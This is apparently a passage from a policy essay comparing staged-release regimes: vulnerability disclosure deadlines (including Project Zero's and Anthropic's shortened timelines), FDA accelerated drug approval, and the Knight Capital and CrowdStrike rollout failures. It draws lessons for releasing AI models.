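CERT/CC normally publishes after 45 days. The Zero Day Initiative, which buys flaws from researchers and passes them to vendors, generally allowed 120 days. In 2022 it cut this to between 30 and 90 days for flaws left by a faulty patch, according to TechTarget's *Zero Day Initiative launches new bug disclosure timelines* (2022). Project Zero allows 90 days, or seven if attackers are already using the flaw. From 2021, if the vendor released a patch on time, Project Zero also withheld the technical details for 30 days after the patch, which Willis (2021) describes as time for users to install it. This "90+30" rule became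 the industry's reference point.

By July 2025, Project Zero had recorded 2,131 reports with a 90-day deadline and had published 95 of them without a patch, so it counts the other 95.5% as fixed in time. That figure includes patches from a 14-day grace period, which the team introduced in February 2015 for vendors that were nearly finished. Of the 1,927 reports since then, vendors fixed 85% within the 90 days and another 12% in the grace period. The large number of patches that arrived just after the deadline fits the model, in which vendors work to the date they are given.

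Project Zero also says that one vendor's response time improved by 40% over seven years and that another doubled the frequency of its security updates. Without a comparison group, it is hard to know how much of this the deadline caused. Faster repairs also don't necessarily make programs safer. Landolt and colleagues cite an earlier analysis by Eric Rescorla, who found no clear statistical evidence that finding and disclosing flaws substantially improves software quality.

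In July 2025 the team began giving notice earlier. About a week after each report, it now publishes the vendor, the product, the date of the report and the deadline, but no technical details. Willis (2025) explains that this is meant to help companies further down the supply chain, such as the phone maker waiting for the chip maker's patch. These companies can now ask their supplier about a flaw they would otherwise have learned of months later.

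Willis argues that the notices don't materially help attackers, since every complex program has flaws. That argument was more convincing in 2025 than it is now. Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* page, which carries the notices, lists 14 reports about Apple's image-decoding software from one day in August 2026. An attacker with a capable AI model might well take that as a hint to search that software for flaws.

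### Meltdown and Spectre

A deadline is harder to agree on when many vendors have to repair the same flaw. Meltdown and Spectre were processor design flaws that let one program read another's data, and together they affected most of the world's computers. Chip makers, operating-system vendors and cloud companies all had to work on the repairs. Any one of them could have exposed the others' customers by publishing its repair early, so they needed a common date.

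Google's Project Zero told the chip makers about Meltdown and Spectre in June 2017, so its usual 90-day deadline would have fallen at the end of August. SecurityWeek reports that Project Zero set the embargo (the agreed period of silence) after consulting the affected firms, and extended it because the repairs were complex. The new date was 9 January 2018, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel, AMD, Google Respond To US Government Meltdown/Spectre Inquiry*. Google was also one of the companies that needed more time.

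Congress questioned Intel, AMD, ARM, Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft about the embargo, according to TechRadar's *US lawmakers grill Intel and company*. Nextgov's *Senators vexed by slow pace of Spectre/Meltdown disclosures* (2018) describes a hearing where senators were angry that Intel had told some customers, reportedly including Chinese companies, before it told the US government. MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Slam Private Sector for Meltdown and Spectre Secrecy* reports that the committee's chairman, John Thune, said that only IBM had contacted the government before the flaws became public and that no vendor had asked CERT/CC to help coordinate. CERT/CC and US-CERT, the government's computer emergency team, learned of the flaws when the public did.

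ITPro's *Intel didn't warn US-CERT of Meltdown and Spectre until hacks were public* reports that Intel defended the delay by saying that no hacker had exploited the flaws and that it had followed the accepted guidelines for coordinated disclosure. Telling few organisations makes sense because any of them might leak. If each had a 1% chance of leaking, telling 12 would carry an 11% risk of a leak, and telling 100 a 63% risk. Project Zero normally declines to share its reports with third parties, citing leaks, slower patching and inconsistent rules about whom to include. But leaving out the official coordinators also caused problems. CERT/CC had no time to prepare, and its first public advice was to replace the affected processors, which hardly anyone could do.

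Publication came on 3 January, six days early and 216 days after the first report. The technology news site The Register had described the problem the day before, which forced the companies to publish early, according to techyes' *Intel meltdown spectre no us goverment warning*. The site's reporters had worked from repairs that Linux programmers were making in public, with the explanatory comments removed. Project Zero considers a public source-code patch usually equivalent to disclosure, even if nobody labels it as a security repair. For open-source software, an embargo therefore really ends on the day the first repair becomes visible, whatever date the vendors have agreed.

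### What a patch tells an attacker

A published patch only partly solves the problem, since attackers can work backwards from it to find the flaw. The 30 extra days in the 90+30 rule were based on the assumption that this would take them a while.

The time attackers need to turn a patch into a working exploit has fallen from days or weeks to hours, according to Landolt and colleagues, and The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* reports an even shorter time. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, writes for Project Zero that zero is now a reasonable, though imperfect, estimate of the time between a patch and an attack.

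Patch installation hasn't kept pace. The median time to patch in Verizon's latest study is 43 days. If half of the remaining unpatched organisations install the patch every 43 days, 62% are still exposed after 30 days and 23% after 90. Even if the technical details had stayed secret, little more than a third of organisations would have patched within the 30-day allowance.

Finders know little about this last step. Project Zero's page has a column for the date each patch is first known to have reached a user's device. On 3 November 2026, the entry was "unknown" for 46 of that year's 57 closed reports. The other 11 give only that date, which doesn't show when most users got the patch.

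*Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, by Taylor Canann, models these users, who install an update only if the protection is worth the trouble, and a hacker who decides whether to search for flaws. Canann finds that disclosure can be the best policy only if searching is easy for the hacker, who will then attack whether or not the flaw is disclosed, so users are better off with a patch. Otherwise, secrecy protects people, and an update mainly endangers those who don't install it. AI makes searching easier, which strengthens the case for disclosure but leaves users who are slow to install updates worse off.

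### Shorter deadlines after AI

Landolt and colleagues set out three conditions that the 90-day norm depends on. Attackers must not already know about the flaw, the vendor must patch it before someone else finds it, and most users must have time to install the patch before attackers can work out the flaw from it.

Evidence of independent discovery is growing. The Decoder describes a 2026 case in which a researcher agreed a five-day embargo with the organisations that distribute Linux. Third parties who had found the same kind of flaw published it within hours, before any of those organisations had a patch ready, and Microsoft confirmed attacks within a day. Google's *Expanding Transparency* reports that its reward programme for outside researchers gets 15 times as many duplicate reports as in 2023. Duplicates grow roughly with the square of the number of reports, so four times as many reports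 could produce this increase even if the same number of people were no more likely to find a given flaw twice. But having more finders makes it just as hard for a vendor to keep a flaw secret as having more skilful ones.

In November 2026 two large finders shortened their deadlines. Project Zero replaced 90+30 with a flat limit, which it had already tried in 2020. It now publishes 90 days after a report, whether or not a patch exists, and plans to cut this to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and 30 days on 3 January 2028. Silvanovich also gives the practical reason that the team finds several flaws a week in products where it once found a few a year, and can't keep negotiating over whether each one counts as fixed.

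The new rule also changes the reward for patching early. The table applies both rules to different patch dates, two of them from Project Zero's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*.

| Vendor patches on | Details public under 90+30 | Details public under the 90-day limit | Details public under the 30-day limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| day 20 | day 50, 30 days after the patch | day 90, 70 days after | day 30, 10 days after |
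| day 47 | day 77, 30 days after | day 90, 43 days after | day 30, 17 days before |
| day 90 | day 120, 30 days after | day 90, the same day | day 30, 60 days before |

Under the old rule, users had 30 days to install a patch, however long the vendor took to release it. Now, each day earlier that the vendor releases the patch gives users another day to install it before the details of the flaw are published, though this helps less if attackers can work out the flaw from the patch.

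Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) sets shorter deadlines. For flaws it reports from 1 January 2027, Anthropic will give vendors 30 days instead of 90 if the severity is high or critical, and 45 days otherwise. It will withhold full technical details for 30 days after a patch, down from 45. Vendors can negotiate more time for flaws that take longer to fix, such as those in critical infrastructure, and Anthropic promises to send a suggested patch or workaround where possible.

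The two policies treat severity differently. Silvanovich argues that it shouldn't affect the deadline, because it doesn't affect how likely attackers are to find a flaw. That may be true, but the expected loss also depends on how much damage the flaw would do. In the model above, doubling both of the users' daily losses shortens the best deadline from 57 days to 40. Project Zero's claim that it reports only serious flaws is a better argument, because a single deadline then does little harm and avoids arguments over ratings.

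The vendors Project Zero consulted worried mainly that a sudden cut to the deadline would reveal unfixed flaws to attackers while vendors were still improving their repair processes. They also warned that they might fix the flaws Project Zero reported ahead of more serious ones from finders without a strict deadline, and that some vendors might give up on a deadline they couldn't meet. Project Zero responded by phasing the cuts in over more than a year.

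The main worry, that publishing unfixed flaws helps attackers, is serious. Project Zero used to argue that publishing a few hardly helps them, because turning a report into a working attack takes considerable skill and effort. It is shortening the deadline because AI has made this much easier, which undermines its earlier argument. In the model, a deadline that vendors will miss isn't justified just because attackers find flaws more often. If $a$ rises from 1 to 4, delay does more damage, but the best deadline is still 57 days. It falls to 30 only if patches become easier to produce, with $k$ at 900 instead of 3240. The case for 30 days therefore rests mainly on Anthropic's other observation, that AI models can now help write patches, and on Project Zero's hope that a firm schedule will make vendors invest in faster patching.

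On 3 November 2026, Project Zero's page listed 84 reports from that year that were at least 30 days old, and vendors had closed only 18 of them within 30 days. Of the 74 reports that were at least 60 days old, vendors had closed 32 within 60 days. Six reports had passed the 90-day deadline without a fix, five of them about Google's own Android and Pixel products. These figures understate how quickly vendors could fix flaws, since they had 90 days and no reason to finish in 30.

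Volunteers did much better than companies. ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines* reports that Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher, warned that the new policy would make maintainers "burn out and give up". Silvanovich replied that volunteer-run projects had fixed every flaw her team reported in 2026 within 30 days, except one that took 31. The page confirms this for Linux and the font software FreeType, which had nine reports between them. But it doesn't show when users' devices received those nine repairs, and one team's reports are a small part of maintainers' workload. According to ITPro, the security firm VulnCheck had already counted 100,000 newly discovered flaws in 2026, more than double the total for 2025.

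OpenAI leaves timelines open-ended by default in *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025), because it expects AI to find more complex flaws that take longer to repair properly. In the model, this policy is the last row of the first table, and it works only if vendors work quickly without pressure. An article summarised in Schneier on Security's *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI* (2026) calls for governments, vendors and infrastructure operators to coordinate patching nationally and internationally. Landolt and colleagues would give defenders a new AI model before attackers can use it, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview.

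The finders' deadlines don't apply to the people who install patches. Ivan Milenkovic of the security firm Qualys points out in Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Project Zero to Cut Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days by 2028* that an organisation that patches once a month is now slower than disclosure. US officials have considered cutting federal agencies' deadline for installing urgent patches from two weeks to three days. One expert quoted by Information Security Buzz objected that three days is too short for organisations that patch by hand, yet gives attackers with automated tools plenty of time. A federal rule wouldn't bind a private hospital, which would still choose when to patch.

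## Accelerated drug approval: release first, proof of benefit later

In the United States, nobody may sell a new medicine until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it. This gives the FDA far more control over timing than the finder of a software flaw has over a vendor. But since 1992, the FDA has approved some drugs before their makers have shown that patients benefit, on condition that the makers complete the proof afterwards.

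### Trial phases as checkpoints

A new drug normally goes through three phases of trials in people. In phase 1, a few dozen volunteers take it so researchers can find a safe dose. In phase 2, a larger group of patients takes it, and researchers look for common side effects and first signs that it works. In phase 3, researchers compare it with a placebo or the usual treatment, normally by assigning patients at random. Each phase is a checkpoint, and to get approval the maker must show that the drug works, not just that it caused no harm in a trial.

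The last phase of trials, phase 3, is slow and expensive. *From Signal to Certainty*, an article on trials of lung drugs, gives a mean of about 630 patients and 38 months for this phase, and a median cost of about $19 million for a pivotal trial, the kind that supports an approval. A trial with 630 patients can still miss rare harms. If half of them take the drug and none suffers a particular harm, the true rate of that harm could still be nearly 1 in 100, by the rule of three.

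### The shorter route

The FDA introduced accelerated approval in 1992, partly in response to the HIV epidemic (Domike, Raju and colleagues, 2024, *Expediting treatments in the 21st century*). It lets the FDA approve drugs for serious conditions that lack good treatments, based on a surrogate measure. This is an early sign, such as a shrinking tumour, that is "reasonably likely to predict clinical benefit", in the words of the law. The drug's maker must then verify the benefit in a confirmatory trial. If the trial succeeds, the FDA converts the approval to a regular one. The FDA's *CDER Drug and Biologic Accelerated Approvals Based on a Surrogate Endpoint* (2025) listed 333 accelerated approvals by June 2025.

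Accelerated approval gets important drugs to patients about three years sooner, according to *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* (Tibau, Hwang and colleagues, 2025). However, the drugs are approved on weaker evidence. Among the 102 cancer approvals in the study, the median pivotal trial had 143 patients, and 69% of the trials had no comparison group.

A surrogate can also mislead, because a drug may shrink a tumour that soon grows back or have side effects that cancel the gain. *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* (Naci, Shahzad and colleagues, 2025) points out that the usual surrogates in cancer trials have only a weak to moderate association with survival or quality of life. For other diseases, Precision Medicine Online's *With New Authorities, FDA Continuing to Balance Access, Uncertainty* describes a study of 37 surrogates, most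 of which lacked strong published evidence.

### Why the second trial runs late

Once a drug is on sale, its maker has less reason to hurry. Suppose a drug earns a profit of $\pi$ per year at full sales, and the confirmatory trial will succeed with probability $q$. If it fails, sales stop. Until the result arrives, the maker earns a share $f$ of the full profit. If the trial finishes a year later, the maker earns $f\pi$ in that year instead of an expected $q\pi$, so it gains

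$$(f-q)\,\pi$$

from the delay. The table gives this gain in millions of dollars for a drug that would earn $100 million per year.

| Profit before the result | Trial has a 60% chance of success | Trial has a 20% chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| None, as under ordinary approval | −60 | −20 |
| Half | −10 | +30 |
| Full, as under accelerated approval at full price | +40 | +80 |

When a drug with accelerated approval sells at full price, its maker profits from delaying the confirmatory trial, whereas under ordinary approval a maker loses money by delaying. The maker gains most from delay when the drug is least likely to work. Before 2022, the FDA could fine a maker at most $1 million for neglecting its trial, according to White & Case's *Accelerated Approval Confirmatory Trials Requirement May Further Complicate Life Science Deals*.

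Even a maker that wants to finish its confirmatory trial may struggle to find patients. Someone who can get the drug from a doctor has little reason to join a trial and risk receiving a placebo. Friends of Cancer Research's *30 Years of Accelerated Approval* describes this as a particular problem for rare diseases other than cancer, which have few patients to begin with.

### How many drugs proved their benefit

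The health department's inspector general (HHS OIG) reviewed all 278 applications that the FDA's main drug centre had approved this way by the end of 2021. According to its report, *Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*, 104 still had incomplete trials, and 35 of those had at least one trial past its original completion date. Four were between five and nearly twelve years late. From 2018 to 2021, the public insurers Medicare and Medicaid spent more than $18 billion on the drugs with late trials.

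The figure of 35 out of 104 is a snapshot, so it doesn't measure the share of makers that finish late. It leaves out trials that had already finished late and includes recent approvals whose trials weren't yet due.

Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff (2024), in *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval*, used public FDA data to identify 129 accelerated approvals between 2013 and 2023, counting each use of a cancer drug separately. More than five years had passed since 46 of these approvals. Confirmatory trials had shown longer survival or better quality of life for only 20 of the 46 (43%). The FDA had nevertheless converted 29 to regular approval, at least nine of them without such proof. Another ten were off the market for that use, and seven were still awaiting a decision after a median of 6.3 years.

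Many conversions to regular approval relied on a second surrogate. Of the 129 accelerated approvals, 48 were converted: 19 based on survival, 21 on progression-free survival (the time until the cancer grows or the patient dies), seven on tumour response, and one despite a negative trial. Cliff warns in AACR's *Accelerated Approval of Cancer Drugs* (2024) that the FDA loses much of its leverage after conversion, because it becomes harder to enforce further trials or withdraw the drug.

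The 43% is not an estimate of how many of the drugs work, because some trials were unfinished and others didn't measure survival or quality of life well enough to show whether the drug works. In slower cancers, later treatments can also make a difference in survival harder to detect, so Cliff recommends collecting good data on quality of life for those cancers.

Liu and colleagues also report that the time to withdrawal fell from 9.9 years to 3.6. Part of that fall may be an artefact of short follow-up. A drug approved in 2017 had been on the market for only about six years when the study ended, so it couldn't have a withdrawal time of 9.9 years. Short follow-up can't explain why the time to regular approval rose from 1.6 years to 3.6, because it would have made that time look shorter.

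The model above predicts that makers of weak drugs will take longer, and Tibau and colleagues found this pattern. Drugs that extended survival in the confirmatory trial reached regular approval after a median of 2.15 years, compared with 3.70 years for the others. But a strong effect also shows up sooner in a trial, so the difference would exist even if every maker worked equally hard. Makers also have some reason to finish their trials. In the study by Liu and colleagues, 30 of the 48 regular approvals covered a different use from the original one, often an earlier stage of treatment with more patients.

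### Aducanumab: one body of evidence, two tests

Aducanumab, which Biogen sold as Aduhelm, removes amyloid, a protein that forms plaques in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. Biogen stopped two identical phase 3 trials in March 2019 because an interim analysis predicted failure. With more data, a high dose appeared to slow mental decline by 22% compared with placebo in one trial, but the other trial showed no benefit.

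In November 2020, the FDA asked an outside panel whether the favourable trial could serve as the primary evidence that the drug works. Ten members voted no, one was uncertain and nobody voted yes. In June 2021 the FDA approved the drug anyway through the accelerated route, using amyloid removal as the surrogate. The panel hadn't considered approval on that basis. Biogen priced the drug at $56,000 per year and had until 2030 to report on a confirmatory trial.

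In April 2022, Medicare, which insures most Americans with Alzheimer's disease, decided to cover amyloid-removing antibodies with accelerated approval only for patients in randomised trials. It would cover such antibodies more widely once they had regular approval, provided that doctors collected data on how patients fared.

The FDA and Medicare reviewed the same trials but applied different legal tests. The FDA had to judge whether removing amyloid was reasonably likely to predict a benefit. Medicare may pay only for treatment that is "reasonable and necessary", and it wanted evidence that patients' health improved. One can consistently think that a drug might well work and that the public shouldn't yet pay for it outside a trial. Policy & Medicine's *HHS OIG Reviews FDA's Accelerated Approval of Aducanumab* (2025) describes a similar distinction within the FDA, where regular approval, unlike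 accelerated approval, normally requires an effect on how patients "feel, function, or survive".

In the model's terms, Medicare cut $f$ almost to zero, so Biogen could earn much money only by finishing the trial. The drug had other problems too. Several large hospitals had already refused to use it, and it had earned Biogen just $3 million in 2021. Biogen gave up on the drug in January 2024. According to Pink Sheet's *US FDA Has History Of Pushing Sponsors On Confirmatory Trials … Sometimes*, the confirmatory trial, which had about 1,000 patients at more than 200 sites, was to end that May, and the licence was to end in November. Medicare's limits had protected patients and taxpayers from an unproven drug, but nobody learned whether it worked.

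Lecanemab (Leqembi), a related drug, fared better under the same coverage rule. The FDA gave it accelerated approval in January 2023, also for removing amyloid. A phase 3 trial had already shown that it somewhat slowed patients' decline. The FDA granted regular approval that July, and Medicare then widened its coverage. A payer's checkpoint delays a drug much less when the confirmatory trial is nearly done at approval.

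The inspector general later reviewed 24 accelerated approvals and found that aducanumab's was generally an outlier, according to Fierce Pharma's *Government watchdog recommends tweaks to FDA accelerated approval program*. The review also raised concerns about two other drugs. Pharmacy Times (2025) lists the problems as reliance on analyses not planned in advance, approvals over internal objections, and poor records of meetings with drugmakers.

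### The reform of 2022

In December 2022, Congress gave the FDA power to require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it grants accelerated approval. Drugmakers must now report the trial's progress about every 180 days, and the FDA can use a faster procedure to withdraw approval if the drugmaker neglects the trial.

The FDA's draft guidance *Accelerated Approval and Considerations for Determining Whether a Confirmatory Trial is Underway* (2025) sets three conditions for a trial to count as "underway". The trial must have a realistic completion date, the drug maker's progress must give sufficient assurance that the trial will finish on time, and the first patients must have enrolled. If the FDA expects recruitment to become especially hard after approval, it may require full enrolment before approval. It may waive the requirement that a trial be underway for some rare diseases, or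 when a trial has to wait for an outbreak.

The main evidence for the rule is that trials already running at approval lead to earlier decisions. In the data of Tibau and colleagues, the median time to regular approval was 2.78 years if the trial was running and 5.59 years if it wasn't. Some of this gap arises because the time is counted from approval, when the first group's trials had already started. The shorter wait still benefits patients, who spend less time taking an unproven drug, but it doesn't show that an early start makes companies work faster. Companies with better drugs may also start their trials sooner.

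Pink Sheet's *FDORA Effect?* reports that ten of the 11 new drugs with accelerated approval in 2023 had a confirmatory trial running or complete. This may be a smaller improvement than it looks, since 79% of the older cancer approvals studied by Tibau and colleagues also had one running. But the FDA has also refused drugs over the trial requirements, including Regeneron's lymphoma drug odronextamab for two uses, according to Citeline's *Regeneron Oncology Setback Delivered By US FDA Crackdown On Accelerated Approval*.

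In 2025 and 2026, having a confirmatory trial under way was often not enough to win accelerated approval. In February 2026 the FDA refused it for bitopertin, a drug for a rare disease that makes sunlight painful, even though Disc Medicine had almost finished enrolling patients in its confirmatory trial. Pharmaceutical Business Review's *FDA issues complete response letter to Disc Medicine's bitopertin NDA* reports that the drug clearly lowered the surrogate, a substance in the blood, but the trials showed no link between that drop and how much sunlight patients could tolerate. In September 2026 the makers of a lung cancer drug withdrew their application after the FDA found their phase 2 data insufficient, according to OncLive's *Ifinatamab Deruxtecan BLA Voluntarily Withdrawn in Previously Treated Extensive-Stage SCLC* (2026).

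Replimune's melanoma treatment shows how unpredictable these judgments can be. The FDA rejected it in July 2025 and again in April 2026. *FDA rejects melanoma drug, again*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that the second application included results from only 40 of the 400 patients planned for the phase 3 trial. In late July an advisory panel voted 10–3 in favour, and the FDA granted accelerated approval soon afterwards, based on a trial in which tumours shrank in about a quarter of 91 patients.

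Replimune expects its first survival data in the second half of 2027 and complete data in 2030, but had only enough cash to last into early 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *Replimune's First Commercial Drug Arrives*. Even if a trial is already under way at approval, the company can run out of money before the trial is finished.

The FDA must also act when a confirmatory trial fails. It granted accelerated approval to Sarepta's Vyondys 53 in 2019 and Amondys 45 in 2021, both for the muscle-wasting disease Duchenne. In November 2025 their joint confirmatory trial showed no significant improvement in movement over placebo. According to BioSpace's *Sarepta Plans FDA Run for Duchenne Exon Skippers Despite Confirmatory Trial Failure*, Sarepta then reanalysed the trial without 23 participants whose data it considered distorted by the pandemic, and added records from over 1,800 treated patients.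 Such records are weak evidence because treated patients may differ from untreated ones in other ways, and choosing what to exclude after seeing the results can bias the analysis. The FDA has until 28 February 2027 to decide on regular approval, according to BioSpace's *Sarepta secures early 2027 FDA decision for Duchenne drugs*, about seven years after Vyondys 53 went on the market.

The sequence can work well if one trial provides both the early and the late evidence. Sibeprenlimab, a kidney drug, received accelerated approval because it reduced protein in the urine, and the trial continued. Brooks (2026) reports in *Sibeprenlimab sBLA Granted FDA Priority Review for Traditional Approval in IgAN* that after two years, kidney function had declined by 4.2 units per year on placebo and risen by 0.3 on the drug. The FDA is due to decide on regular approval in April 2027.

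### What waiting would have cost

Naci and colleagues cite imatinib as an example of a drug whose early approval brought large survival gains. The FDA approved it in 2001 for chronic myeloid leukaemia because it cleared cancerous cells in trials without a comparison group. Patients in the last stage of the disease usually had only months to live. If the FDA had waited years for a survival trial, many of them would have died before getting the drug.

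Naci and colleagues also estimated the gain from early access across 90 uses of cancer drugs. About 179,000 Medicare patients received the drugs between accelerated approval and either a final decision or the end of 2020. Early access gave them an estimated 76,164 extra years of life, or an average of about five months each. Three approvals, one for melanoma and two for lung cancer, accounted for 68% of the total. More than half of the patients took drugs for uses with no demonstrated survival benefit, and 17% took drugs for uses that later lost approval.

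The defence of early approval is that a few great successes can outweigh many disappointments, and that nobody can reliably pick out the successes beforehand. Naci and colleagues' estimate of the years of life gained depends on some generous assumptions. If a prescription could have been for either of two uses, they assigned it to the one with a survival benefit, though they tested how much this mattered. They also didn't adjust the years for quality of life, so the side effects of useless drugs don't reduce the total. Early access cost Medicare an extra $20.1 billion, or about $263,000 per year of life gained. That figure was about $26,000 for melanoma and $4.5 million for breast cancer.

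### How AI differs

A drug's formula stays the same, so when the results of a confirmatory trial arrive, they still apply to the product that patients are taking. AI developers, however, keep changing their models. A cancer drug whose confirmatory trial is already running typically takes 2.78 years to get regular approval. If each leading AI model held the lead for seven weeks, there would be about 20 leading models in that time. To keep the evidence valid, a developer would have to leave its model unchanged, as in Qi's waiting-period model.

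Drug regulators can also count patients. Trial staff know who took the drug and who didn't, and researchers can estimate from insurance claims how many people used it after approval. An AI developer can count accounts on its own service, but it rarely learns what happened to the people using them, and nobody knows how many people use a model with published weights. The victims may not be users, as when an attacker uses a model to shut down a hospital and its patients are harmed. A developer that wants a comparison group would do well to recruit one before release, for the same reason that Congress wanted drug trials to start early.

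Finally, the FDA can withdraw an approval, and pharmacies then stop selling the drug. But withdrawal is slow when the maker resists. The FDA approved Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth, in 2011. The confirmatory trial failed in 2019, but the FDA didn't complete the withdrawal until 2023. Most AI models have gone on sale without any approval that a regulator could revoke.

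## Knight Capital and CrowdStrike: rollouts that were incomplete or skipped the stages

Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, and CrowdStrike, a security company, both had staged rollouts but suffered disastrous failures, in 2012 and 2024 respectively. Staged release should work better for software than for almost anything else, because a company can try an update on a few machines in the morning and remove it by the afternoon, whereas a drug's confirmatory trial takes years and withdrawing the drug can take years more.

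### How engineers stage an update

Engineers call the first small group a canary, after the birds that miners took underground to detect poisonous gas. Google's *Canarying Releases* defines canarying as deploying a change to part of a service for a limited time and evaluating it. The rest of the service keeps the old version as a control group. Comparing the service before and after a full update is less reliable, because Monday's traffic differs from Sunday's regardless of the software.

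The guide gives the example of a faulty version that fails 20% of requests. If the company installs it everywhere, 20% of all requests fail. If it sends the new version only 5% of traffic, the overall failure rate is $0.05\times 0.20=1\%$. Engineers might miss such a small rise, so their monitoring has to show the two versions separately.

The team also needs a rule for stopping. It chooses a few measures, a dozen at most, starting with problems that users notice, such as failed requests and slow responses. For each measure, it sets a limit on how much worse the canary may perform than the control group. Limits that are too strict cause so many false alarms that staff start to ignore them, while limits that are too loose let faulty updates through. If the canary exceeds a limit, the team pauses the rollout and returns to the old version (a rollback). Otherwise, it moves on to a larger group.

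Rollback matters because testing before a release never finds every problem. Hilton (2017), in *Reliable releases and rollbacks*, writes that after many outages, Google now assumes every new release may contain bugs, some of which appear only in real use.

### Knight Capital: seven servers out of eight

On 1 August 2012 the New York Stock Exchange was due to open a new programme for small investors' orders. Knight, which handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares, had written new code so its customers could take part. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) investigated what went wrong, and Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings in the SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013).

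The new code was for Knight's order router, a program that split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. The router still contained an old function, Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg sent small orders until a counter showed that the customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't retest Power Peg. After that, Power Peg would have kept sending orders indefinitely if anyone had switched it on.

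The new code was meant to replace Power Peg, and it reused Power Peg's flag, a yes-or-no marker on an order. From 27 July, Knight installed the code on a few servers at a time over successive days. A technician forgot one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work.

After the market opened on 1 August, the seven updated servers handled the flagged orders correctly. On the eighth server, the same flag started Power Peg, which turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades over about 45 minutes. Knight bought about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and sold short another $3.15 billion. It lost over $460 million on these positions.

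The table shows why the mixture was worse than either version.

| Code on the server | Orders without the flag | Orders with the flag |
|---|---|---|
| Old | Normal trading | Power Peg starts and doesn't stop |
| New | Normal trading | The new programme works as intended |

A Knight server was dangerous only if it ran the old code and received flagged orders. That combination did not exist before the update, when no orders were flagged, and it would not have existed after a complete update, because every server would have had the new code.

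Knight installed the code in stages, but this couldn't reveal the problem because the new function went into use on every server on the same morning, when the exchange's programme opened on 1 August. Before then, the servers probably had no flagged orders to process.

Knight had one late warning. Some flagged orders arrived before the market opened, and from 8:01 an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". The first e-mail came 89 minutes before the market opened, but Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

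Google's 5% example assumes that a faulty server harms only the requests it handles. At Knight, each of the 212 orders produced an average of about 19,000 trades, so the damage was large even though only a small share of orders was affected. A small first group is safe only if something also limits what each member can do. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares piled up, but hadn't connected the limit to anything that could stop trading. The router also didn't compare outgoing orders with incoming ones.

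### The rollback that spread the fault

While the orders were still going out, Knight's staff tried removing the new code from the seven servers where it worked. Flagged orders kept arriving, so Power Peg started on those servers too. If the router divided orders evenly among its servers, about eight times as many orders were now going wrong as before.

Removing a recent change is usually a sensible first response, but here it restored the old code while incoming orders still carried the flag that made that code unsafe. Knight would also have had to remove the flag or disconnect the router from the market. Comparing the servers with one another, as Google recommends for canaries, could have shown that seven were behaving normally and one wasn't. But the staff had no written guidance for such an emergency, and they looked for the cause while the system kept trading.

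The SEC concluded that a simple double-check of the installation could have prevented the episode. Knight had also had a warning the previous October, when a trading desk mistakenly used test data in the live market and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that problem but didn't check whether its other systems could send mistaken orders. It paid $12 million to settle the case, the first the SEC brought under its 2010 rule on brokers' access to markets. The penalty was small compared with the trading loss, and the risk of such a loss had already given Knight ample reason to be careful. Its failure is therefore hard to blame on an ability to pass the harm on to others, as a drugmaker can when it delays a trial.

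### CrowdStrike: two channels, one of them staged

CrowdStrike's security software, Falcon, monitors computers for signs of an attack. It runs a program called the sensor on each machine. Part of the sensor runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where an error can crash the whole computer.

Before July 2024, CrowdStrike updated Falcon through two channels. The first carried new versions of the sensor, which went to CrowdStrike's own machines, then to early adopters, and then to everyone else. Customers could choose which of their machines got the newest version and which stayed one or two versions behind, according to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). The second channel carried small data files describing patterns of suspicious behaviour. Adam Meyers, a CrowdStrike senior vice president, told a U.S. House subcommittee that the company released 10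 to 12 of these updates a day and sent them "to all customers in one session".

According to The Record, Meyers said CrowdStrike hadn't treated the files as code because they contained only configuration information. This was a poor reason for skipping the stages, since in Google's experience most incidents begin with a change to either the program or its configuration.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the fault to sensor version 7.11, which introduced a type of pattern with 21 inputs but supplied only 20. The mismatch was harmless as long as a pattern accepted any value for the last input, because the sensor then never tried to read that input. CrowdStrike's tests all used such patterns, and so did the first four patterns it released.

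On 19 July a new pattern required a specific value in the 21st input. CrowdStrike's automatic checker approved it because it was also written for 21 inputs. On customers' machines, the sensor tried to read past the end of the input list, and Windows crashed.

| Date in 2024 | Event |
|---|---|
| 28 February | Sensor 7.11 becomes available to all customers |
| 5 March to 24 April | CrowdStrike releases four patterns of the new type without trouble |
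| 19 July, 04:09 UTC | The faulty file goes out |
| 19 July, 05:27 UTC | CrowdStrike withdraws it |
| 22 July | CrowdStrike introduces automated repairs |
| 29 July | About 99% of Windows sensors are back online |

The file was available for 78 minutes. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that it affected 8.5 million machines. That was less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many of them ran airlines, hospitals and banks.

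CrowdStrike took 78 minutes to withdraw the update, but its customers needed up to ten days to recover. Withdrawing it protected machines that came online later, but did much less for those that had already crashed. Many of these couldn't restart, so technicians had to start repairing them by hand. Meyers told the subcommittee that he had offered to drive ten hours to help one customer. Microsoft observed that organisations with recent restore points (saved copies of a working system) recovered faster.

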